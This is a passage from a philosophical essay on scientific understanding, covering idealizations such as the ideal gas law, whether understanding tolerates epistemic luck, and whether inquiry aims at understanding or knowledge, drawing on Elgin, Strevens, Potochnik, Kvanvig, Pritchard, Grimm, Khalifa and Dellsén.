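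His answer depends on the idea of a *difference-maker*, a factor whose removal or change would have changed the outcome being explained. On his view, a good idealization distorts only factors that make no difference, and the distortion makes their irrelevance easy to see. A physicist who sets the attraction between molecules to zero and still gets the right pressure has shown that attraction didn't matter. Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, call this "flagging" an irrelevancy. If the physicist had included the correct attraction, her audience might have thought it contributed to the result.

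Whether a factor makes a difference depends on how precisely we describe the outcome. *Idealisations in Economics*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, uses Strevens's example of Boyle's law, that pressure times volume stays *roughly* constant at a fixed temperature. When we are explaining only the rough value of a quantity, we can leave out factors that affect only its exact value. Attraction between the molecules makes no difference to why the carbon dioxide in 25 litres has a pressure of about 1 bar, but it explains most of why the pressure is 0.994 bars rather than 0.998.

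This gives Strevens a clearer test than "true enough", since he can say which distortions are harmless and why. But the hot gas in the table is a problem for this test. At 1,000 K the ideal law is off by only 0.6% even in half a litre, because the two corrections nearly cancel. If we can trust van der Waals's equation that far, the size of the molecules alone raises the pressure by about 9%, and their attraction lowers it by nearly as much. Strevens could correctly reply that the two together make no difference to the rough pressure, but a student who took each zero to mean that the factor didn't matter would be wrong about both.

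Another objection is that some models distort the factors that do matter. According to *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, most accounts of how models explain require them to represent these factors accurately, but scientists explain some things with models that are distorted throughout. The article proposes to justify these models by universality, the fact that systems with very different physical features can behave alike on a large scale. The drops from the tap are an example of this.

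### One pattern among many

Potochnik agrees that idealizations may distort difference-makers, and builds her account around this. In her view, countless causes affect any one event, but people can follow only simple patterns. She holds that we understand something scientifically when we grasp a causal pattern that it really exhibits and that bears on what we want to know about it. Grasping the pattern includes knowing roughly where it stops holding.

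She imagines a can of hairspray in a parked car on a hot day. As the can heats up, the pressure inside it rises, in line with both the ideal gas law and a version of van der Waals's equation. The car is hot because sunlight comes in through the windows more easily than infrared radiation from the warm seats gets out, which is the pattern of the greenhouse effect. All of these patterns are real. Someone who wants to know why the can might burst will ignore different things from someone who wants to know why the car is so hot.

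Her best example of a distorted difference-maker comes from biology. In any finite population, some genes become more or less common by chance, which biologists call genetic drift. Biologists who assume an infinite population remove drift from their calculations. This assumption helps them understand how natural selection contributed to a trait, even when drift also affected the outcome, provided that drift didn't swamp selection. But it prevents them from understanding how drift contributed. If they want to know about all the important influences on the trait, the assumption helps only if drift wasn't one of them.

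On this basis Potochnik proposes that a claim is acceptable when its distance from the truth is insignificant, given the claim's role in the representation and the representation's purpose. Strevens would presumably say that the three biologists want to explain different things, and that drift makes a difference to only some of those things. That would bring the two views close together. But Potochnik thinks an idealized account can explain the actual outcome even though drift affected it. She says the same of the ideal gas law when attraction between molecules makes the real pressure differ "some, but not too much" from the prediction. She gives no figure for how much is too much, and could hardly give one when there are so many possible purposes.

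Potochnik also argues that Elgin's theory excludes many of her own examples. In *True Enough*, a representation is acceptable only if it belongs to an account in *reflective equilibrium*, a set of commitments that fit together and that people endorse on reflection. But idealizations from different models often contradict one another. A chemist who uses the ideal gas law assumes that the molecules in a cylinder don't attract each other, but assumes that they do when she switches to van der Waals's equation. Elgin mentions that physicists treat the nucleus of an atom as a drop of liquid for some problems and as a rigid shell for others. If all acceptable claims about the nucleus have to fit together, at least one of these descriptions is unacceptable. Potochnik would rather give up the demand that scientific representations cohere.

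Elgin could answer that the physicist is committed only to treating the nucleus as a drop for one set of problems and as a shell for another, which involves no contradiction. This seems to me the natural reply, but the claim that a nucleus behaves like a drop of liquid in certain respects may be true. If it is, Elgin's example no longer shows that understanding can consist of falsehoods.

### Getting truths out of falsehoods

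Insa Lawler is among the philosophers who hold that what we understand is still true. She argues that a falsehood can enable someone to understand without being part of what that person understands. On her account, a scientist extracts truths from a false model, and only those truths are part of what the scientist understands. In the gas example, one such truth would be that the size and attraction of the molecules hardly affect the pressure when the gas is thin. Lawler can still accept that the falsehood is useful precisely because it is false.

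*Models Don't Decompose That Way* challenges views of this kind by arguing that many of the best scientific models can't be divided into accurate parts that explain and inaccurate parts that do no harm. The derivation of the ideal gas law has this problem to some extent, since every step assumes a particle that crosses the box unhindered. But the objection is stronger against Strevens than against Lawler. Strevens needs the false parts of the model to be the ones that don't matter, while Lawler only needs to separate the true conclusions a scientist draws with the model from the false ones. She could do this even if every part of the model were false.

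Sullivan and Khalifa go further than Lawler. They argue that the false part of an idealization contributes only convenience to understanding, by which they mean that it makes calculation easier and makes certain things stand out. They try to show this for each of the leading accounts in three steps. First, the idealization makes something easier to calculate or notice. Second, a more accurate description would yield the same results with more effort. Third, the idealization works only to the extent that it approximates the more accurate description.

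For gases, the more accurate account is the virial equation. For one mole it is PV/RT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …, where B reflects the forces between pairs of molecules and C the forces between groups of three. As the volume grows, all the terms after the 1 shrink towards zero, which leaves the ideal law. So a physicist can show that the forces don't matter in a thin gas without pretending that there aren't any. She can also see when they begin to matter. Using van der Waals's constants for carbon dioxide at 300 K, B is about −0.10 litres, so the first correction is −0.4% at 25 litres and −21% at half a litre. The ideal law leaves out attraction at both volumes. If she concluded from this that attraction is irrelevant, she would be right at 25 litres but wrong at half a litre, and she would need the virial equation or an experiment to distinguish the two cases.

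A defender of Elgin or Strevens might reply that making the right thing stand out contributes to understanding. Sullivan and Khalifa answer that prejudices and illusions can stand out just as clearly as facts. They also deny that a falsehood becomes valuable just because people needed it to find a truth. People might realise that Einstein's IQ has no effect on gases only because they accept a story in which gas particles are a community of thinking beings that has banished him. It would be odd to count that story as a contribution to physics.

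Sullivan and Khalifa claim only that existing accounts of idealization can do without the idea that falsehoods have such value, and that those who believe in it now have to provide an argument. But "convenience" may be too weak a word. Someone who can't solve an equation can't answer many what-if questions with it, and so doesn't grasp much by means of it. Sullivan and Khalifa anticipate this objection and distinguish between a model's being *legible*, or easy to follow, and its providing understanding of the phenomenon. They allow that scientists may get understanding only from models they can follow, but they see no reason to count ease of calculation as valuable for knowledge or understanding. I doubt the line is so easy to draw, because the student in Rancourt's example who could do nothing with Einstein's equations lacked more than convenience.

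### Accepting without believing

Nawar offers a way to keep the ease of use without the falsehood. A chemist can hold that *approximately* PV = nRT, which is true of thin gases and just as easy to calculate with as the exact equation. Instead of holding that molecules have no size, she can hold that their size doesn't matter at low pressures. Nawar argues that such truths are better than the falsehoods they replace. If a student thinks the ideal gas law is exactly true, learning the truth that it is only approximate surely improves her understanding.

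Elgin had considered restricting laws in this way and rejected it, again with the help of Grice. Snell's law describes how light bends when it passes from one material into another, and it is accurate only for materials in which light behaves the same in every direction. She argues that writing this restriction into the law would suggest that the law is no use for other materials, though it is often nearly right for those as well. Nawar replies that a physicist can state the restriction and add that the law is a good rule of thumb elsewhere. Nawar also replies that what a sentence suggests affects how well people communicate, not how much the speaker has grasped. Both replies seem right to me, and they also weaken Elgin's argument against the virial equation, since a physicist working alone can ignore the small terms without misleading anybody.

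Jones, in *Don't Blame the Idealizations*, reaches a similar result by a different route. He argues that the conditions under which an idealized law is valid are part of its content, so its idealizations don't make it false. On this view, a chemist who uses the ideal gas law to predict 49.9 bars for the half-litre cylinder has applied the law outside those conditions rather than shown it to be false. But she then has to know the conditions, which aren't part of the formula PV = nRT.

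Even if some falsehoods are indispensable, for example because a derivation won't work without them, scientists can use them without being committed to their truth. Nawar points to a distinction that Elgin herself adopts from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. To *accept* a claim is to use it as a premise for some purpose, while to *believe* it is, roughly, to be disposed to feel that it is true. Elgin recommends that scientists accept felicitous falsehoods, not that they believe them. Someone who thinks that truth is the basic aim of inquiry objects only to believing falsehoods, and so can let a physicist reason from particles without size as long as she doesn't think there are any.

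This shows that the physicist's *beliefs* can all be true, but it doesn't settle whether understanding requires truth. Elgin can agree and still maintain that the physicist's understanding consists partly in what she reasons with. Like Rancourt's student of Newton, the physicist calculates with the false assumption, not with the true belief that it is harmless.

### What remains in dispute

Potochnik, in *Abandoning Veritism*, observes that each side now accepts most of what the other claims. Those who require truth accept that idealizations help scientists explain things. Those who don't require it accept that an explanation must be accurate in some respect.

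They also agree that a distortion is harmless only relative to a question and a range of conditions. Elgin says that an inaccuracy which helps for one purpose may mislead for another. Strevens's test gives different results depending on the outcome to be explained. Potochnik's criterion explicitly includes the purpose, and Nawar's true replacements for the falsehoods include the conditions under which they hold. For example, we can ignore the attraction between molecules if we want a rough estimate of the pressure of carbon dioxide in 25 litres at room temperature, but not if the volume is half a litre, and never if we want to know why the gas turns into a liquid. The same applies to any other simplified account, including one of an AI model.

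They still disagree about whether the falsehood itself contributes to understanding. Potochnik argues that those who think understanding requires truth can't easily explain how scientists behave. Scientists still use the ideal gas law even though they have van der Waals's equation, and biologists still assume that successful strategies simply spread even though they could model the genes. If truth were the aim, she says, scientists should be replacing these models with more accurate ones and combining them into a single account. Instead they keep many accounts of the same thing, each suited to a different interest. Sullivan and Khalifa can explain why scientists keep inaccurate models, since scientists may keep a model indefinitely for convenience without thinking that its falsehoods add to their understanding. Keeping many accounts isn't decisive evidence for Potochnik's view either, because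 different questions about a gas can have different true answers.

One could also say that the ideal gas law is strictly true of a pattern that real gases exhibit more or less closely. Potochnik accepts this but denies that it rescues the truth requirement, because we wanted to explain the gas, not the pattern. No real gas consists of particles without size. Her opponents would answer that nobody who understands gases believes that one does.

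Elgin's own position is unclear. *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods* argues that her view is best read as giving falsehoods only instrumental value, so that they help us understand without providing understanding themselves. De Regt concludes that truth seems to have no special role in her theory. The underlying disagreement is about whether a person's understanding consists only of what she believes about the world or also includes the assumptions she reasons with. If it consists only of her beliefs, Lawler and Nawar can account for the ideal gas without any falsehoods. But if it also includes her assumptions, the particle without size is part of how a physicist understands the gas, although she has never believed in it.

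## Can understanding come from a lucky or unreliable source?

A person can arrive at an entirely true explanation by luck. Luck of this kind can prevent knowledge. For example, a woman who reads the right time from a stopped clock doesn't know what time it is. If such luck doesn't also prevent understanding, someone can understand why a thing happened without knowing why it happened. Understanding would then not be a kind of knowledge, even if it always requires truth.

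### The Comanche and the house fire

In 2003, Jonathan Kvanvig described a reader who wants to learn why the Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America. She takes a history book off a shelf, and everything in it is true. She sees how the facts explain one another and can answer any question about them. But most other books on the subject are full of errors, and she had no reason to prefer this one, so she was lucky to pick it. Kvanvig concludes that she understands the Comanche's dominance without knowing these facts about them, because understanding depends on how she connects the information, not on how she got it.

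Kvanvig later gave a more extreme example of luck, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. The book itself is inaccurate, but the reader's dyslexia happens to turn every false statement into a true one. Kvanvig holds that even this reader could gain understanding.

Duncan Pritchard gives a different house-fire example from the one about the child. The owner, whom Khalifa (2013) calls Nero in *Understanding, Grasping and Luck*, comes home to find his house in flames and asks a firefighter what caused it. She correctly tells him that it was a faulty breaker box, the panel that cuts off the current when a circuit overloads. But most of the people there in firefighters' uniforms are on their way to a costume party and would have given him a false answer. Pritchard holds that Nero doesn't know why his house burned down but does understand why, since he has the true beliefs he needs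 and got them from a real expert.

### Gettier luck and environmental luck

Pritchard distinguishes two kinds of luck. In *Gettier luck*, a belief is true only by accident, because something other than the fact produced it. A shepherd mistakes a shaggy dog in his field for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. He is right, but only because one is standing behind the dog. In *environmental luck*, the fact does produce the belief, but the person could easily have been wrong in those surroundings. A driver looks at a real barn and believes that it is a barn, without knowing that nearly all the other "barns" in the county are painted fronts that would have fooled her just as easily.

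The dyslexic reader has Gettier luck, while Nero and the reader with the one good book have environmental luck. Most philosophers think both kinds rule out knowledge. Kvanvig holds that understanding is compatible with both. Pritchard and Alison Hills hold that it is compatible only with environmental luck. On their view, Nero would not understand if a partygoer had invented the story about the breaker box and happened to be right. Stephen Grimm and Khalifa deny that luck gives any good reason to separate understanding from knowledge.

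Nero's ability to answer what-if questions doesn't support Pritchard's middle position. He could say just as much about what would have prevented the fire whether he heard the explanation from the firefighter or from the partygoer. If grasping the explanation were all that mattered, Nero would understand equally well in both cases, as Kvanvig thinks. Pritchard therefore needs a separate requirement about where the explanation came from, and he has to say why a room full of impostors doesn't violate it.

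### Grimm's cases

Grimm begins with a case of Gettier luck. The CIA slips a drug into Albert's coffee, and he hallucinates his dog bumping into a table and knocking a vase to the floor. By coincidence, this is really happening in front of him. Albert's beliefs are true and he connects them correctly, but Grimm denies that he understands why the vase fell, since he could as easily have hallucinated a cat.

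In Grimm's next case, Becky accurately sees a blacksmith bring his hammer down on a chestnut, which shatters, and she correctly concludes that the blow shattered it. But the smith usually heats his anvil and times his swing so that the hammer only grazes the nut as it bursts from the heat. Today he forgot to heat the anvil. On almost any other day Becky would have drawn the same conclusion and been wrong, so Grimm says she doesn't understand why this chestnut shattered.

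The verdict on Becky is less secure than the one on Albert. She can correctly say that this chestnut would have stayed whole if the smith had missed. But she would be wrong about the next chestnut and about what usually happens in the smithy. So perhaps she understands this one event but not the wider subject.

Grimm then asks what is wrong in the Comanche case. One possibility is that the book is a bad source. Its author may have built his theory on a single example, or invented his facts and been right by chance. In the first case, the author doesn't understand why the Comanche dominated the plains, and it is hard to see how a reader who relies on him could. In the second, a reader who pieces the invented facts together has achieved something, but Grimm thinks she still doesn't understand the Comanche. He imagines lightning striking a swamp and producing an exact copy of a good history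 book. Someone who read it might understand the logic of the story, or how things would go for some possible tribe. Grimm says she would need a firmer connection to the actual Comanche to understand them.

The other possibility is that the book is a good source among bad ones. Grimm grants that the reader may then understand, but he argues that she may also know. He borrows a case from the philosopher John Hawthorne in which six children each get one of six books, only one of which correctly names the capital of Austria. Asked which child knows the capital, people pick the one who read "Vienna", although that child got the right book by luck. They are much less inclined to say the child knows if the book's author got "Vienna" from a Ouija board. They also hesitate if the child had already believed twenty books of lies before opening the accurate one. Grimm finds that in each variation our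 willingness to say "understands" rises and falls with our willingness to say "knows".

His claim that the Vienna child knows fits a little awkwardly with his claim that Becky doesn't understand, since he attributes her problem to her environment too. He could answer that the child's book is reliable, whereas watching the hammer is a bad way to find out why chestnuts burst in that smithy.

In a later paper, *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Grimm is more willing to grant that understanding can be lucky. When we ask whether someone grasps how an effect depends on its cause, we seem to care more about whether she has this ability than about how she acquired it. But he suggests that the same may be true of knowing a cause, if this means grasping the dependence and not just accepting a sentence about it. Lucky understanding would then be a lucky kind of knowledge. He offers this tentatively,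 and it requires him to give up the rule that no knowledge tolerates such luck.

### Khalifa's argument from rival explanations

Khalifa argues that Nero is a poor example of understanding without knowledge, because he may not understand and may well know.

Pritchard agrees that a person who understands must have reached the correct explanation through a reliable ability. Khalifa infers that she must be able to tell correct explanations from incorrect ones. In the case of the fire, she considers the possible causes, works out what traces each would have left, and rejects those whose traces are missing. Nero does none of this. Khalifa compares two other people at the fire, Tommy and Mira. Tommy can spot a real firefighter but would believe any explanation a firefighter gave him. Mira can't tell firefighters from partygoers, but she can tell a good explanation of the fire from a bad one, whoever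 offers it. Mira clearly understands, but it is doubtful whether Tommy does.

Khalifa means the understanding typical of established science, and allows that lower standards may apply to laypeople. By those lower standards, Nero presumably understands something, since an adult has some idea of how bad wiring starts a fire.

To judge whether Nero knows, Khalifa compares him with a bystander who sees the outlaw Jesse James's mask slip during a robbery. The bystander knows who robbed the bank, even though he wouldn't have seen the face if he had stood somewhere else. Khalifa thinks that Nero, like the bystander, was lucky only in the evidence he got. But without that luck, the bystander would have had no belief about the robber, while Nero would have had a false belief about the fire. That makes Nero more like the driver among the painted barns than Khalifa allows, though he is also like the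 child who read "Vienna".

Khalifa therefore offers a better test case. Fiona, a firefighter, does an exemplary job of examining the embers and correctly concludes that the breaker box caused the fire. A grounding wire shorted at the same moment. It didn't cause the fire, but if it had, it would have left the same traces, and Fiona would still have blamed the breaker box. Nobody told her the cause, so her conclusion doesn't depend on a lucky choice of informant.

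Khalifa argues that if Fiona's success is environmentally lucky, she doesn't understand why the house burned. Such luck means that a rival explanation could easily have been true and that she can't rule it out. Someone who can't rule out such rivals isn't a reliable judge of explanations, and understanding requires a reliable judge. To support the link between reliability and ruling out rivals, Khalifa points to controlled experiments, which scientists design to exclude rival explanations. He also imagines a colleague, Keisha, who concludes only that either the box or the wire was to blame. Keisha seems the better judge, although Fiona has the right answer.

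Fiona does seem to lack some understanding. If asked whether the house would have burned had the breaker box been sound, she will say no, but the shorted wire might have started a fire anyway. Her luck concerns the wiring, which is part of what she is trying to understand, whereas Nero's concerns the people standing in the street, who have no bearing on how the fire started. So Khalifa's argument works well for Fiona, but it doesn't show that Nero understands any less because he was lucky.

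Khalifa ends by conceding that, if someone insists that Fiona understands, he can agree that she does to some degree, but less well than a person who could rule out the wire. Lucky understanding would then be an inferior substitute for knowing the explanation. This gives Pritchard what he wanted, a person who has some understanding without knowledge, but Khalifa replies that nobody engaged in serious inquiry should want to stop at lucky understanding.

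### Evidence against the source

A person can also lose knowledge by learning something that gives her reason to distrust it. In *Understanding without Justification or Belief*, Dellsén argues that she can still have understanding. In his example, Alice has failed every school assignment this year. She then encounters geometry for the first time and finds a correct proof of Pythagoras's theorem without help. To her it feels no different from her earlier failures, so she has good reason to think she has failed again. Because of her record, she isn't justified in believing the theorem and so doesn't know it, but Dellsén says she clearly understands it.

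In Dellsén's other case, Bernie, a retired mechanic, reads in the newspaper that a convicted con man is coming to town and that nobody should believe anything he says. The con man's car breaks down outside Bernie's house. He accurately describes how it behaved, and Bernie correctly diagnoses a broken timing belt. Bernie isn't justified in trusting the con man's description, but Dellsén thinks Bernie understands what is wrong with the car.

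In both cases, someone understands a thing but also has evidence that undermines their justification and plays no part in explaining the thing. Alice's marks are not part of the proof, and the man's criminal record is not part of why the car stopped. Hills has a similar example, in which you correctly conclude from a textbook that Napoleon was a great leader and then ignore a trusted teacher who denies it merely out of dislike. Dellsén prefers Bernie's case because the teacher's word only outweighs the book, whereas the newspaper's warning removes any support the trickster's description gave.

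Alice's case is more convincing, because her proof doesn't depend on anyone's word. Bernie certainly understands what would be wrong with a car that behaved as the man describes, but it is doubtful that he understands this car, for the reason Grimm gave about the book from the swamp. *Understanding without Justification and Belief?* (Park 2018) objects more generally that if understanding needed neither justification nor belief, we could infer nothing about the world from what we understand. Bernie, for instance, couldn't conclude that the car needs a new belt, which is a serious problem if we want understanding in order to act on it.

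### What people say about lucky understanding

Much of this dispute rests on what philosophers find natural to say about odd cases. Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo, in *Folk Attributions of Understanding*, tested other people's judgments in five online experiments. American adults read a short story and rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that its main character "knows" or "understands" something. The researchers excluded 250 of 710 participants, nearly all for misreading the story, but found the same general pattern with those people included.

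| Experiment | Participants kept | Lucky case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 154 | Becky sees the one chestnut that the hammer really shatters | No significant drop for either verb |
| | | Becky hallucinates what is really happening | Both drop to about the middle of the scale |
| 2 | 46 | The same two cases, with each person rating both verbs | High for the first case, middling for the second |
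| 3 | 80 | Lightning creates a man with true beliefs about Mercury's orbit | Both drop slightly |
| 4 | 82 | One accurate Comanche book among inaccurate ones | No significant drop |
| 5 | 98 | A true Comanche book whose author hallucinated its contents | Both drop, except for "knows the history" |

None of the experiments found that luck reduced people's willingness to say "knows" more than their willingness to say "understands", as Kvanvig would predict it should. In the two Comanche experiments, people were slightly more willing to say that the reader knew than that she understood. The results fit Grimm's claim that the two judgements move together, but not his verdict on Becky, to whom participants readily attributed both knowledge and understanding. They also fit Pritchard's claim that understanding is compatible with environmental luck, but participants treated knowledge as compatible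 with it too.

Kvanvig and Grimm both appeal to what we would say, so it matters if most people wouldn't say it. But such ratings can't show whether Becky really understands, because people may overlook an accident they would think important on reflection. Wilkenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small and that their main conclusion rests on finding no difference. They also didn't test whether people would trust or consult a lucky person less. Even if two judgements always rise and fall together, it doesn't follow that understanding is a kind of knowledge.

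Carter, Pritchard and Shepherd (2019), in *Knowledge-how, Understanding-why and Epistemic Luck*, tested the prediction that luck undermines understanding why as much as it undermines knowledge. The more expertise in philosophy participants claimed, the more their answers tended to go against this prediction. Training may help people notice a real difference between understanding why and knowledge, or it may teach them to expect one, and the correlation doesn't show which.

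### True by luck, or false for good reasons

Someone can hold that understanding tolerates luck without holding that it tolerates falsehood. Kvanvig accepts almost any accident in how a person came by her beliefs, but he requires the central ones to be true. Catherine Elgin allows central claims to be false but requires the account to respond to evidence. Copernicus, for example, had good reasons for his theory even though it was partly false. The dyslexic reader's account of history is true, but the reader has no good reason to believe it, and those beliefs hardly respond to evidence.

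A teacher would also discover the two faults in different ways. She can find out that Clara is wrong about the seasons by asking her about Christmas in Sydney. Questions about the Comanche wouldn't reveal that Kvanvig's reader was lucky, because all her answers are right. The teacher would have to ask where the reader got them and look at the other books on the shelf. The reader herself may notice nothing until she wants to know something her book doesn't cover. If she goes back to the same shelf, she will probably learn something false and trust it just as much.

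## Should inquiry aim at understanding or at knowledge?

If understanding is a kind of knowledge, as reductionists hold, it makes little sense to ask which is better. Grimm, in *The Value of Understanding*, compares this to asking why jogging is better than exercise. He suggests comparing understanding with knowledge *that* something is so, and only when both concern the same thing, since understanding why a feather drifted to the left is surely not worth more than every known fact. A fairer comparison is between a man who understands why his house burned down and a man who knows only that faulty wiring caused the fire.

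### The road to Larissa

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates observes that a traveller with a true belief about the road to Larissa will get there just as well as one who knows the way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge*, Plato still prefers knowledge because it is tied down. If the road at first seems to lead the wrong way, the traveller who knows the way will keep going, but the one with only a true belief may turn back.

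Jonathan Kvanvig sets a harder test, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* explains. He argues that knowledge is worth pursuing for itself only if it is worth more than any of its parts, because otherwise we would care only about the parts. The woman who read the right time from a stopped clock had good grounds for her true belief. She lacked knowledge only because the belief was true by luck, and she would have caught the two o'clock train anyway. Kvanvig concludes that knowledge fails the test, but he thinks understanding passes because seeing how a set of truths fit together is worth more than having the same truths as a list.

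The argument does more to support understanding than to undermine knowledge. If the woman relies on the same clock tomorrow, she will probably miss her train, so anyone who will use a source again has some reason to care whether it was right only by luck.

### What the Moon has to do with the tides

Pritchard (2016), in *Seeing It for Oneself*, asks when an inquirer may properly stop. In his example, someone curious about the tides asks an expert, who tells her that the Moon's gravity causes them, and that their strength varies because the Moon's distance from the Earth varies. She believes him, so she now knows why there are tides. But all she knows about gravity is that it keeps us on the ground, and she can't see how it would move the sea. Pritchard says she will keep asking questions, and ought to. Someone who was generally content to stop at this point would lack an intellectual virtue.

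She is missing a lot of physics, none of which she could have worked out from what the expert told her. The Moon pulls hardest on the water nearest to it, less hard on the Earth's centre, and least on the water on the far side. In the simplest model, the near water moves ahead of the Earth and the far water lags behind, so the sea rises on both sides and most coasts have two high tides a day, where she would probably have expected one. Tides depend on the *difference* in pull across the Earth, which shrinks with the cube of the distance, while the pull itself shrinks only with the square. The Sun pulls on the Earth about 180 times as hard as the Moon does, but it is about 390 times as far away, so it raises tides less than half as high.

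In *Understanding Why, Knowing Why, and Cognitive Achievements*, Lawler borrows a question from Skow. A listener who is told that Suzy threw a rock because Billy had been ignoring her may ask, "What does that have to do with it?" Lawler thinks a person needs an answer to this question to understand why something happened, but not to know why.

One could reply that the expert did finish the first inquiry, and the inquirer then began a second, into *how* the Moon causes the tides. That describes the case just as well, but anyone who gives this reply concedes that people who ask why something happens usually want more than the name of a cause.

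Pritchard doesn't think every inquiry aims at understanding. Suppose a police constable has to find out whether the animal in a zoo's zebra enclosure is a zebra or a cleverly disguised mule. If a trusted informant tells her it is a zebra, she can usually close the case, because nobody asked her to explain anything. Pritchard concludes that knowledge always closes a well-run inquiry, but that an inquiry into why something is the case often needs the special kind of knowledge that understanding involves. Pritchard later adds, in *Understanding and veritism* (2024), that this view is compatible with treating truth as the basic good of inquiry, because a person who cares about the truth will want to understand it.

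### The unplugged dryer

Pritchard also argues that understanding is always an achievement, and that achievements are worth having for their own sake. He defines an achievement as a success that a person owes mainly to her own ability. A visitor to Chicago who asks a local for directions to the Sears Tower learns where it is, but the local deserves most of the credit, so the visitor's knowledge is not an achievement. Some successes are too easy to have special value, so Pritchard counts only those in which someone overcomes a significant obstacle or uses significant skill. He thinks understanding always meets this standard.

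In *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem*, Carter and Gordon argue against Pritchard that understanding why something happened can take very little ability. Their character Lauren would need great ability to work out why M-theory, a theory in physics, needs exactly eleven dimensions, but almost none to work out that her tumble-dryer has stopped because somebody unplugged it. She still understands why it stopped. If Pritchard denied this, he would also have to deny most of the understanding we ordinarily credit people with. Carter and Gordon also describe Forrest, a novice fire officer who isn't very bright. He notices faulty wiring in a burnt-out house and remembers from his first days of training that it causes fires. He understands why the house burned down, though an expert on combustion who has studied the site understands it far better.

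Grimm objects that a person can also get understanding from someone else. If a fire chief explains to an adult how the wiring caused the fire, the adult may understand, although nearly all the credit belongs to the chief. Lawler thinks the objections from Grimm and from Carter and Gordon can be answered. But she agrees that Pritchard's claim is false, because people can get at least some explanatory stories whole from someone else.

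These cases show that understanding isn't always hard to get or specially valuable, but not that the inquirer was wrong to want more than the expert's answer about the tides. Carter and Gordon themselves think that understanding a whole subject has special value, and that understanding why one thing happened has it only when it draws on such wider understanding. The difference lies partly in which what-if questions a person can answer. Lauren can say little more than that the dryer would have kept running if it had stayed plugged in. Someone who understands how the tides work can also answer questions about new cases, such as a planet with two moons.

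Grimm, following the philosopher Philip Kitcher, illustrates this difference with students who can recite Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) but often do badly when they have to apply it to a new problem. People who grasp how things depend on one another can predict and control them. Grimm finds this practical reason for valuing understanding harder to doubt than the purely intellectual one.

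### What knowledge does better

In the thirteenth century, monks at St Albans wrote a table of the times of high water at London Bridge for each day of the Moon's cycle. Newton did not explain the tides until 1687. A boatman could use the table without any idea why it worked, and he could pass its contents on to another boatman in a sentence. Understanding is much harder to pass on this way. The fire chief succeeds only because his listener already knows roughly what electricity and fire do, whereas the child in Pritchard's earlier example learned almost nothing from the same words.

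Knowledge is also easier to check. The boatman can check the table's time for one day by standing on the bridge, and if it is wrong, he can correct that entry and keep the rest. Checking whether somebody understands the tides takes many questions, and the examiner has to decide how much each wrong answer matters. But the table is no help with a harbour further down the coast, or with the Thames after engineers have deepened it.

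Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never says why. They think we should use its answers. Doctors relied on general anaesthetics for more than a century without fully knowing how they worked, and they still don't fully know how lithium works as a medicine. But a society that had only the oracle's answers couldn't explain why a vaccine worked, or carry on if it lost the oracle. So they propose recording such results as verified but not yet understood, and giving priority to explaining them. They admit the drawback that researchers who are explaining a treatment that already works aren't looking for a new one.

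Heidari and Mohseni don't object to relying on experts. Not everyone who uses a result needs to understand it, as long as someone in the community does. For example, a patient can rely on a doctor who understands a drug and whom others can question.

### Einstein and the wandering particles

Philosophers of science disagree in a similar way about what counts as progress. Alexander Bird holds that a science progresses over an episode exactly when scientific knowledge increases. Dellsén, in *Scientific Progress*, holds that it progresses exactly when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or predict more aspects of the world than before. Most famous discoveries meet both conditions, but Einstein's 1905 work on Brownian motion, the random movement of tiny particles in water, may not.

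Einstein worked out that if water consisted of molecules in constant motion, they would jostle a floating particle at random, so the distance it typically travelled would grow with the square root of the time. He calculated that a particle a thousandth of a millimetre across would move about six thousandths of a millimetre in a minute, or about twice as far in four minutes. But some leading scientists still doubted that molecules existed, and Einstein wrote that his data weren't precise enough to say whether this was the motion botanists had seen. The French physicist Jean Perrin began to confirm the predictions in 1908.

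Dellsén holds that Einstein's explanation of Brownian motion increased understanding in 1905, even though nobody yet had enough evidence to know that it was correct. Bird must say that most of the progress came later, once physicists had that evidence. He could add that they did learn in 1905 how a particle *would* move if molecules were real.

The case depends on Dellsén's view that people can understand something without being justified in believing the explanation, which he defends with Alice's geometry proof. Park (2017), in *Does Scientific Progress Consist in Increasing Knowledge or Understanding?*, argues that Dellsén's objections to Bird fail, and that growing understanding can't account for progress if scientists need only accept a theory, rather than believe it, to understand. In *The Noetic Approach*, a later version of his account, Dellsén says that progress consists in making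 information public so that others can understand more. Einstein's paper could then count as progress because it gave its readers an explanation they could use, whatever they believed about molecules.

Dellsén also denies that more knowledge is always progress. If a team measured every pebble on a beach, Bird would have to call the result progress, though he could say it was very small. Dellsén would call it progress only if the measurements helped someone explain or predict something. His answer seems better for the pebbles, but his account has more trouble with Perrin. Physicists could already use Einstein's explanation, and Perrin mainly gave them good reason to believe it. It would be odd to deny that this was progress. Science seems to have needed both Einstein's explanation and Perrin's evidence.

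### The feeling of understanding

People who aim at understanding need to be able to tell when they have it. Zagzebski thinks they always can, by reflection. Hempel, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distrusted the feeling of understanding because science needs accounts "capable of objective test". The philosopher J. D. Trout gives examples of how badly the feeling can mislead. People once thought they understood how black bile caused melancholy, and many have thought they understood how the stars at their birth shaped their fortunes, though neither connection exists.

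Henk de Regt responds by separating the feeling of understanding from understanding itself, arguing that a person can have either without the other. This answers the charge that understanding is merely subjective, but it also means that inquirers can't rely on the feeling to decide when to stop.

Grimm tries to save part of Zagzebski's claim. An astrologer can tell by reflection that he has a model of how human affairs depend on the stars and that it makes sense to him, but not whether it is accurate. Kvanvig has suggested that understanding is valuable because it satisfies our desire to make sense of things, and that the "aha" experience ends inquiry. Grimm objects that the astrologer shouldn't stop inquiring just because everything seems to fit, since we want to actually make sense of the world, not just seem to.

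People can also think they know something when they don't. So the feeling is a special problem for understanding only if people misjudge what they understand more than they misjudge what they know.

### Zips, locks and helicopters

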